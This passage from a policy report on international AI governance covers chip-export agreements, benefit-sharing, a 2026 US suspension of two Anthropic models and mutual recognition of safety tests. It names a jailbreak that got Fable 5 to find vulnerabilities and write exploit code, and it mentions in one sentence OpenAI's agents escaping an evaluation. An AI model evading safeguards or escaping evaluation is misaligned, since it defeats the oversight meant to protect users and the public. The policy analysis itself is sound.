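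State D would have to regulate dangerous models that companies develop or deploy on its territory. It would monitor the largest customers of its data centre and help keep restricted chips and models from non-members. D's own law would still govern models without dangerous capabilities, so most of its companies would see little change.

The agreement depends on its members' control of the chip supply chain. In 2024, O'Keefe put the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe at more than 90% of the chain's total value. He also noted that China was trying to build an independent chip industry. If China succeeds, the threat of expulsion will deter members less. O'Keefe argues that sharing would serve American security, but he concedes that multilateral arms control has often lacked money.

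Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers a narrower reward. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. These chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so the restriction would not affect ordinary electronics. A state that failed the compliance assessment could try again after changing its rules.

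Belfield would introduce chip controls in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Suppliers would then document each chip's movements and submit to random audits. Later chips would carry security features. Members would use the system to withhold chips from states outside the agency only after these steps.

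Even if supplying governments wanted nothing from D, they would have a reason to take part. Belfield compares a state that sells computing power without safety rules to a tax haven. If D became such a "compute haven", developers could move their riskiest training there and undercut companies in states with stricter rules. A supplier can prevent this by making D's chip supply depend on D's safety rules.

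If D joined, it would have to regulate its data centre and track its chips. A state that never buys chips in large quantities would lose nothing by staying out, so access to chips is a weak incentive for the poorest countries. Access matters more to states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield expects might resent the limits.

Belfield's agreement would also give states a clearer route to better access than some national export controls do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Biden administration rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of chips and model weights, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. D can't easily become a close ally, but it could pass a law and admit auditors to qualify under Belfield's agreement.

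### A menu of shared benefits

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out options that negotiators could combine. States or companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI. Recipients would owe nothing in return unless the supplier attached conditions, such as joining a safety agreement.

Several states could share a pool of compute, much as European governments pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. Users would apply for time on the machines, and member states would agree on the selection criteria with the people the pool was meant to help. Wealthier states could also pay for cloud computing, support open collections of training data or fund research posts in countries that lose many engineers to foreign companies.

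Many of these benefits would be useless without basic infrastructure. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. If D had frequent power cuts, an electricity grid might be a better reward than a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could fund digital infrastructure and development projects immediately, because the risks are low.

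Sharing technology can also encourage a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which help from the leader brings a lagging state close enough to compete, when it would otherwise have stayed out. This risk is greatest when the leader shares weights, training methods or large amounts of compute. Cash or a medical application would do less to close the gap, although money can also buy chips.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

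The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is the usual precedent for offering technology in return for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. It also calls for attention to the needs of developing regions.

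Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can count a state's uranium, but Article IV, which promises help with peaceful nuclear technology, sets no amount, price or deadline for that help. Stauffacher (2026) writes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that many people in the Global South believe the wealthier countries have not fully honoured the bargain. Stauffacher concludes that access to AI must be real, funded and early if states are to accept binding duties in return. A schedule of benefits like the one in the WTO's procurement agreement would make an undelivered benefit as easy to detect as a missing test.

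Article III is the model for Belfield's chip controls. It allows parties to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. But it requires safeguards only on the exports and the material they produce, so a state outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and make weapons elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, largely closed this gap in 1992 by requiring inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities.

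India could not meet this requirement. It had never joined the treaty, it had nuclear weapons, and its 1974 test had led exporters to form the group. In September 2008, after pressure from the United States, the group gave India a waiver. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, allow inspections of the civilian facilities on an agreed list, and continue its voluntary pause in testing. It kept its weapons and left some reactors uninspected.

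The waiver made membership less valuable relative to staying out. India could now buy fuel and reactors from the same suppliers as South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the treaty in 1991. Unlike a non-party seeking the Montreal Protocol's exception, India did not have to accept the nuclear treaty's central duty, which is to have no nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the waiver replied that India would never have disarmed to get fuel, and that the deal brought more of its reactors under inspection. No party left the treaty because of the waiver, but this is weak evidence that it did no harm, since states also stay in the treaty to keep their neighbours from building weapons. The waiver more clearly damaged the rule's credibility, because other governments learned that a state with a large market and a powerful partner could refuse the main duty and still get the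 trade.

An AI agreement would probably face more pressure for such exceptions. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so refusing to sell them hurts more businesses on both sides. AI chips also have fewer suppliers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of item on the nuclear suppliers' list, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. A smaller group of sellers can coordinate more easily, though each seller also has more to gain from an exception.

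Requiring unanimity would be a weak safeguard. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, yet several governments that had objected to India's waiver eventually gave way. Drafters could instead write minimum duties for any exception into the treaty and give existing members the right to the same terms. A powerful member could still try to amend the text, but it would have to show the others what they would lose from the exception.

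### Benefits for states that stay outside

Withholding everything from outsiders gives them a reason to join, but also a reason to steal weights or rush to build their own models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design meant to avoid this. Nine founding democracies would jointly develop AGI, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

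States outside the project could still be "in good standing" if they did not train models above a limit, initially 10²⁷ operations, without the project's permission, and did not attack its members. In return, they could buy hosted access to certain models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these states' sovereignty. A state that broke the conditions would lose these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade.

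D could keep the basic benefits just by not training very large models, which it had no plans to do. Members would get more, including votes and the right to buy frontier chips, but they would have to invest and accept the project's other rules.

The arrangement is therefore less generous than it first appears, because outsiders must still show restraint in return. It also may not pay China, the most important outsider, enough. Forethought would reserve 10% of the project's equity for states in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. If the project made $100 billion in a year and every state outside the founding nine qualified, China would receive about $1 billion. Abecassis and colleagues put China's expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly $100 billion.

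If AGI earned trillions, China's share would be much larger, and the promise about sovereignty might matter more to Beijing than the money. But China would have to trust that promise after giving up the models that might have helped it respond if the promise were broken. Forethought invites China to join as an ordinary member, though the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the founders together 67%. Since decisions about standing require two-thirds of the votes, the founders could make them without other members' votes.

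Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and says its details are almost certainly wrong. The basic argument for offering benefits to outsiders doesn't depend on those details. Members gain whenever they lose less by providing a benefit than they would from the theft or race it prevents.

Some benefits are worth sharing even without conditions. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. AI tools that detect new diseases or defend networks could be shared in the same way, because an outbreak or a computer worm in one country can spread to others. But a model that finds and fixes security flaws can also help attackers, so members could share the fixes more widely than the model.

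### Pooling resources to build a model

Abecassis and colleagues compare their proposed partnership of mid-sized economies with three other ways of getting access to frontier AI:

- Importing closed models is cheap at first, but the supplier can restrict them.
- Open models reduce dependence but lag behind the frontier.
- National companies give a state partial control, but each country pays for its own infrastructure and probably still falls behind.

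The case for pooling rests on the large fixed cost of training. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten equal partners would pay about $2 billion each, plus the cost of staff, electricity, repeated training runs and, before long, newer chips. According to the source of the projections, the method has serious limitations.

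The partners would start far behind the United States. In the October 2025 data Abecassis and colleagues use, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the American total. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would help considerably. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership wouldn't have to match American spending if it used its resources better, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models came fairly close to the frontier for less money.

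The partnership could also recruit widely. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes researchers who left their home countries long ago, so it is a better guide to whom the partners could invite than to who would come.

Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences in proportion. State D might join as a research partner if it couldn't contribute enough for full membership. It would have a say in the model's development and could adapt it for local use. In return it would have to contribute resources, whereas under the other proposals it would mostly have to regulate.

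Pooling would not make the members independent immediately. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. If the United States objected to a new competitor, it could withhold the chips. But the Netherlands has the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea and Japan supply other essential parts. Those governments could offer a secure supply of machines and parts in return for a secure supply of chips. Because each side would need what the other supplies, they would have a better basis for specific reciprocity than D has bargaining alone.

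Another frontier developer could also make a race more dangerous. The partners could limit this risk by testing their model to a common standard before release and letting other states join on the same terms. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a commitment to responsible development would attract researchers who are uneasy about the large companies.

They also argue that a group with differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology. This would protect D from being cut off suddenly over an unrelated dispute. But the group would also find it harder to suspend D for stopping its safety tests, since any partner that sold a lot to D might object. The founders would therefore need to agree on the grounds for suspension, and on who decides, before any of them had sales to protect.

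## How the United States restricted and restored access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, and it lifted the order 18 days later. In September it asked American companies not to give new models to Britain's official testers until US authorities had tested them. By mid-October it had reversed this position. Several of the governments that lost access belonged to an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, so these events are a rough test of whether membership secures access without a treaty guarantee.

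### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

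At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given no specific details of its security concern. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

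Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The administration thought that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim by trying the same code on other models. If the claim is right, this jailbreak gave foreign users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government may still have feared that the next jailbreak would release more dangerous capabilities, since only Fable 5's safeguards separated it from Mythos 5.

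The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets his department confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is an export at all, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival laboratory can train its own model on the answers to vast numbers of prompts, a technique called distillation. The rule that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet his order covered every foreign national. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

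The procedure should worry allies as much as the law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not required it (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore cut off every allied country in an evening, without waiting for the State Department to consider the diplomatic consequences.

### Why Americans lost access too

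The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order applied to a French engineer visiting Boston but not to an American in Paris. Many people also use a model without logging in to the developer's site. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which pass on requests from whoever is using them. Anthropic might therefore see only one customer when a bank's ten thousand employees use its models.

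An agreement that reserved hosted access for its members could face the same difficulty. Hosted access is a benefit of membership only if the developer can exclude non-members, and on 12 June Anthropic could do that only by shutting out Americans as well. Negotiators could make this easier by basing access on the country where a customer's account is registered rather than the user's nationality, though some non-members would then get in through accounts in member states. For a model like Mythos 5, members would probably want developers to check identities in advance, which is practical for a few hundred approved organisations but much harder for a public product.

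### How the models came back

Britain asked for an exemption within days. Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, had his officials lobby Washington over the weekend, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the United States refused. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source familiar with the matter who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, and reports that American officials indicated any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide.

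Anthropic meanwhile negotiated directly with the US government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also refuses harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research.

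On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Axios reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the whole order. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. All the organisations that had regained Mythos 5 were American, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its partners abroad.

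The settlement was close to specific reciprocity. Anthropic offered tests, information and better safeguards, and the US government let it sell its models again. But the settlement was between one government and a company, so countries such as Britain and Japan had no commitments under it. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on terms that their own governments had no part in setting, and the promised early access went only to US agencies.

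Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it undercut global safety and governance. Government concerns had also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages that same month.

### The "trusted partners" idea

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. On the first evening, several delegations raised the ban with the Americans, mainly Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, describes a plan to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

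A reciprocity rule would need the trusted partners to be countries. If France were the partner, a French hospital would have access because France had accepted certain duties, and the hospital could lose access if France neglected them. If the hospital itself were the partner, the United States could approve it and refuse the French government's own cyber agency, and France would have no duties to accept and no standing to object.

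President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In a more modest joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, found that nothing conclusive had come of the meeting. It also shows that the term "trusted partner" was in use before the summit, in an executive order of 2 June that provided for the US government to see certain models before any other such partner did.

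The term "trusted partner" remained in use, but mostly for companies. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major US firms and government agencies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later reported on a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies advanced models before the public. In August the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

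Under the American framework, partner governments weren't allowed to read the conditions, so they couldn't work to meet them and could only try to stay on good terms with the officials who keep the list. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it.

Some thresholds may be worth keeping secret, because attackers could use a published one to work out which models are worth stealing. That doesn't explain why a partner government's duties should be secret too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something much closer to a reciprocity rule. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), he said that partners should be part of the process and apply similar standards in controlling the technology, rather than have controls imposed on them.

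### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, often before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, and for the first time the institute did not help test an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

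Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official explained that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

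Both accounts describe a request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls it an order. The distinction may have meant little to the companies, because after June they knew that the government could follow a request with an export control.

The official's reason is sensible but incomplete. If a model can break into American networks, the US government will want to repair them before anyone else learns how. Britain wants early access so that it can repair its own. But pre-release access ends at launch, so the country that tests second may get none. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch. If US testers take three weeks, British testers have one. If the Americans take all four, the British see the model when everyone else does, even though nobody refused them access. To prevent this, an agreement would have to guarantee a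 minimum number of days for testing or let both institutes test at once.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the White House would again let AISI test leading models before their release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his lobbying, while Narayan mentioned a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives. Neither LBC nor NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* mentions any new duty that Britain accepted in exchange. When a reporter asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

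The reports don't settle why Britain succeeded in October after failing in June. One possible reason is that it asked for much less, since one testing agency is easier to trust than a whole population. Another is that the institute offers something in return. It is the best-funded government body that regularly tests these models, and its findings can help American developers fix their safeguards. This second explanation would be encouraging for reciprocity, because it would mean that a smaller state can earn access by being useful. However, a personal appeal from a friendly government may have mattered more.

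### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including critical minerals. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel also signed its founding declaration. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

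On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of its Pax Silica partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

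The signatories call for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions. They say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could endanger national security, and they want to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation and security. Neither VOA nor A News mentions a promise of access to models.

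The table compares each partner's ties to Pax Silica with its access to the restricted models.

| Partner | Tie to Pax Silica | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel | Founding signatories in December 2025 | The June directive barred their nationals |
| European Union | Joined in late June 2026 | Joined during the ban; still seeking Mythos on 1 July |
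| Britain | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | No exemption in June; lost some pre-release testing in September; regained it in October |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | The June directive barred its nationals |

The June directive shut out the founding members' nationals on the same terms as Chinese nationals, six months after those countries had joined. The EU and several European governments signed up to help secure American supply chains during the same weeks that Washington was denying them access to American models. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said the EU hoped to gain access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

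Pax Silica members got no priority over other countries when access returned. Lutnick first approved a list of American organisations, then lifted the controls for the whole world. This is better evidence that members got nothing for their loyalty than the June ban, which is weak evidence because it treated all foreigners alike and so could not have favoured anybody. Still, it would be unfair to call the lack of priority a broken promise, since Pax Silica was about supply chains.

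Members may still benefit from the partnership, for example by getting help against a mineral supplier that tries to coerce them. This is diffuse reciprocity, which works fairly well among states that need each other about equally. A government that wanted model access in return for policing smugglers would have to put that exchange in writing, and the working group on AI adoption might be a reasonable place to start.

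### What each side can withdraw

Suppose state A suspends state B's access to its models for a month. B loses 10 units of value through lost work and weaker cyber defences, while A loses only 1 unit through lost sales. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic for most pairs of states. A will suspend access whenever it thinks the security benefit of a month's suspension is greater than 1 unit. B can't deter this by closing its own models to A, because it has none that A wants.

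Now suppose B also makes a machine part that A needs. If B stopped deliveries, A would lose 6 a month and B would lose 4. If B is sure to respond to a suspension this way, A will suspend access only when the security gain exceeds 7. But stopping deliveries would raise B's own losses from 10 to 14, so A may doubt that B would do it.

British institutions drew similar conclusions from the June ban. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that the US government has shown it can withdraw models by decree, just when network attackers and defenders are coming to depend on them. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology.

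#### The American case for keeping control

Washington had security as well as commercial motives. In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Such users can misuse a model without stealing it. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversary country from stealing their models.

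A supplier would therefore be reckless to promise never to suspend access, and its partners shouldn't want that promise either. If criminals were using a jailbroken model to attack hospitals in Japan, the Japanese government would want Anthropic to switch it off within the hour.

The stronger complaint is that the order was too broad. Lutnick's stated concern was military intelligence services, but his order also stopped a hospital in Osaka from checking its own software. He could have limited it to the countries of concern, though he might have answered that Russian agents can open accounts in Osaka. A proper review could have tested that answer, but it would have had to be quick, because the ban ended long before the Vienna Convention's usual three months for objections would have run out. Plans to guarantee access are of little use unless they limit emergency suspensions. An AI agreement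 that allowed such suspensions could require the supplier to give members its reasons within, say, three days and let a panel hear objections within ten.

#### The levers that partners hold

*Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, argues that Europe needs leverage, such as an indispensable part of the AI supply chain, to guarantee its access to the best models (described in New Statesman, 2026). Dutch chipmaking machines arguably give Europe that leverage already. Some Pax Silica members have minerals, and Gulf states can offer energy and sites for data centres.

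These levers are powerful but slow. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, existing factories would keep running for a while, and the embargo would first hurt manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had done nothing wrong. An embargo might work in a dispute that lasts for years, but it would have been useless against a ban that took effect in 90 minutes and ended in 18 days.

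Partners may also have made these levers harder to use by signing the San Francisco Declaration. A member that withheld minerals to protest a model ban would be causing a supply chain disruption, which the signatories have promised to oppose together. But the declaration also covers software as a sensitive technology, so a member could argue that abruptly losing American models is a disruption too. The United States would surely reject that reading, but the argument would still let partners raise the matter under the declaration.

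Energy leverage is easier to limit. A Gulf government could delay permits for new American data centres while leaving existing ones open, which would disrupt the supplier's plans without affecting current users. American developers could respond by building elsewhere, so the threat works best when electricity is scarce in the United States.

Customers can put pressure on the United States by switching to other AI suppliers, without any embargo. Macron argued at Evian that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. The threat to switch is more credible than a Dutch embargo because switching protects the customer and doesn't require a sacrifice to punish anyone. RUSI expects restrictions to push countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models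 to customers in Africa and Latin America. A group of British companies has announced plans for a sovereign frontier model.

Switching has a drawback, though, because open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months, and a hospital under attack may need the better model now. It is also hard to say whether the fear of losing customers helped end the June ban, since Lutnick credited a security review. A gradual effect is more likely. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

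## Market access and recognition of foreign safety tests

A state with no frontier developers still has customers whom foreign developers want to reach. Its government can let a company sell a frontier model there only if the model passes agreed safety tests. Governments already set conditions like this for cars, medicines and toys without needing the exporting country's permission.

### A joint condition by middle powers

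In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argued in a Project Syndicate commentary that middle powers should set such a condition together. These are states with significant economic and diplomatic weight, but much less than the United States or China. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they might include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. Companies could sell into the combined market only if they accepted common requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and jointly monitor incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

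Governments that want companies to run safety tests need both a large combined market and a common test. Suppose a company expects to earn $20 million a year in each of six countries, and a full set of safety tests costs $50 million a year. If only one country demands the tests, the company leaves it, because staying would lose $30 million a year. If all six demand the same tests and accept one set of results, the company earns $120 million, spends $50 million on testing and stays. But if each country insists on its own set, testing costs more than the company earns in each country, so it leaves all six.

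Companies have withdrawn or withheld products from Europe, though not because of safety tests for frontier models. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. It restored the service about four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones for several months, citing EU competition law. In 2024 Meta declined to release models in the EU that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Italian case suggests that one country's regulator can get changes quickly if they are easy to make. A company that can't tell what the regulator will accept may delay its release or stay out of the market.

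Waiting also hurts customers. If the tests took three months, buyers could lose up to half of the lead that Abecassis and colleagues estimate the best closed models have over open ones. During those months, criminals elsewhere might use the model while the coalition's hospitals could not use it to find their own security weaknesses. Members could shorten the wait by testing the model before its worldwide release, if the developer gave them access, or by letting approved network defenders use it early. A company might still stay out of a profitable market if it feared that larger markets would adopt the same condition.

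Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks safety advocates in middle powers should give up the "unrealistic pursuit of leverage" and work on making AI deployment go well at home. *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, published by BetaKit, quotes a policy adviser who expressed a similar doubt at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the bargaining chips, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition that would have them.

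A pause is a much larger demand than a condition of sale, though. Canada has no authority over a training run in California, but it can decide which models a Canadian bank may buy. Leicht accepts this legal distinction as fair, and adds that developers can't feasibly build a wholly separate AI product for one market. If he is right, tests for the coalition's market could change the model everyone gets.

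They might also change very little. A company can keep one model and put stricter safeguards on the version Canadians use, so that it refuses more of their requests. To affect how the company builds the model, the coalition would have to test it with the safeguards off as well.

Some likely members may not want any new rules. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* finds that many American partners, including those in the EU, have shifted their focus from AI regulation to economic growth. The Washington think tank Brookings favours a collective effort by middle powers but says it should stay modest and aim to preserve some choice and bargaining power.

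A condition of sale also can't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. For example, foreign governments could not have prevented the escape of OpenAI's agents from an evaluation in July 2026 by banning their sale. The condition also doesn't work well for weights that anyone can download for free. It works best for hosted models with paying customers, especially banks, hospitals and public agencies, which a regulator can identify and fine.

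### How mutual recognition works

In the example, the company stayed because six countries accepted one set of results. That kind of acceptance requires mutual recognition, under which one state accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own. Mutual recognition can start with a single laboratory and a single kind of test, whereas Trager and colleagues' proposal, which would limit trade with uncertified states, would require assessing a country's whole regulatory system.

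Suppose Canada and South Korea both require tests for cyberattack risk, and a Korean developer wants to sell its model in Canada. The two governments would have to settle four matters:

1. **Equivalent rules.** Officials compare what the two laws demand. They may decide that both protect the public equally well, in which case a model that meets the Korean rules can enter Canada. Or they may keep the rules separate and let a Korean laboratory test the model against the Canadian ones. This requires less faith in the other country's law, but the developer still has to satisfy both.
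2. **Trusted testers.** Each government names the laboratories it vouches for, and the other checks their staff, security and independence. A Korean laboratory that earns most of its income from one Korean developer would be a poor choice. Canada might watch some tests and repeat a few at random.
3. **Shared evidence.** The laboratory sends Canada a report that identifies the exact model and how it ran the tests. A certificate that says only "passed" would give Canadian officials no way to notice a mistake.
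4. **A right to suspend.** If Canada finds that the model helps people break into its power grid, it can stop sales that day. If one laboratory proves careless, Canada can drop it and keep accepting the others.

The right to suspend needs a deadline for giving reasons, or Canada could use it to protect a Canadian developer from Korean competition. Sharing evidence is also risky, because a detailed report on a dangerous model may help an attacker. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian safety institute's approach, which is to publish as much as possible about aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as biological or cyber test data and successful jailbreaks. The two governments could exchange those details in confidence, because officials need them to judge how hard a tester tried to break a model.

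Recognition also gives laboratories an incentive to be lenient. If a certificate from any member gives access to every member's market, a developer will prefer the quickest and least demanding laboratory. The EU has had this problem with medical devices. A German body certified the quality system of a French company that made breast implants, and in 2010 French inspectors found that the company had used industrial silicone. The certifier had mostly checked documents and had announced its visits in advance. A laboratory testing AI could miss a great deal in the same way if it relies on a developer's own account of its model.

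### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The European Union and the United States tried mutual recognition on a large scale in an agreement that took effect in December 1998. Both sides kept their own rules, but an American body could certify a product to European requirements, and vice versa. The agreement had six annexes, each covering one sector, and their results differed greatly.

| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
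|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked | The US regulator was willing to let private bodies certify equipment |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Worked | The tests were well established and the same US regulator was in charge |
| Recreational boats | Worked | US rules already left most checks to manufacturers |
| Electrical safety | Failed | The US workplace safety agency insisted on approving each laboratory itself |
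| Medical devices | Never operated fully | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its own judgement on foreign assessors |
| Inspections of drug factories | Stalled, then worked under a new annex from 2017 | The FDA at first could not establish that European inspectorates were equivalent to its own |

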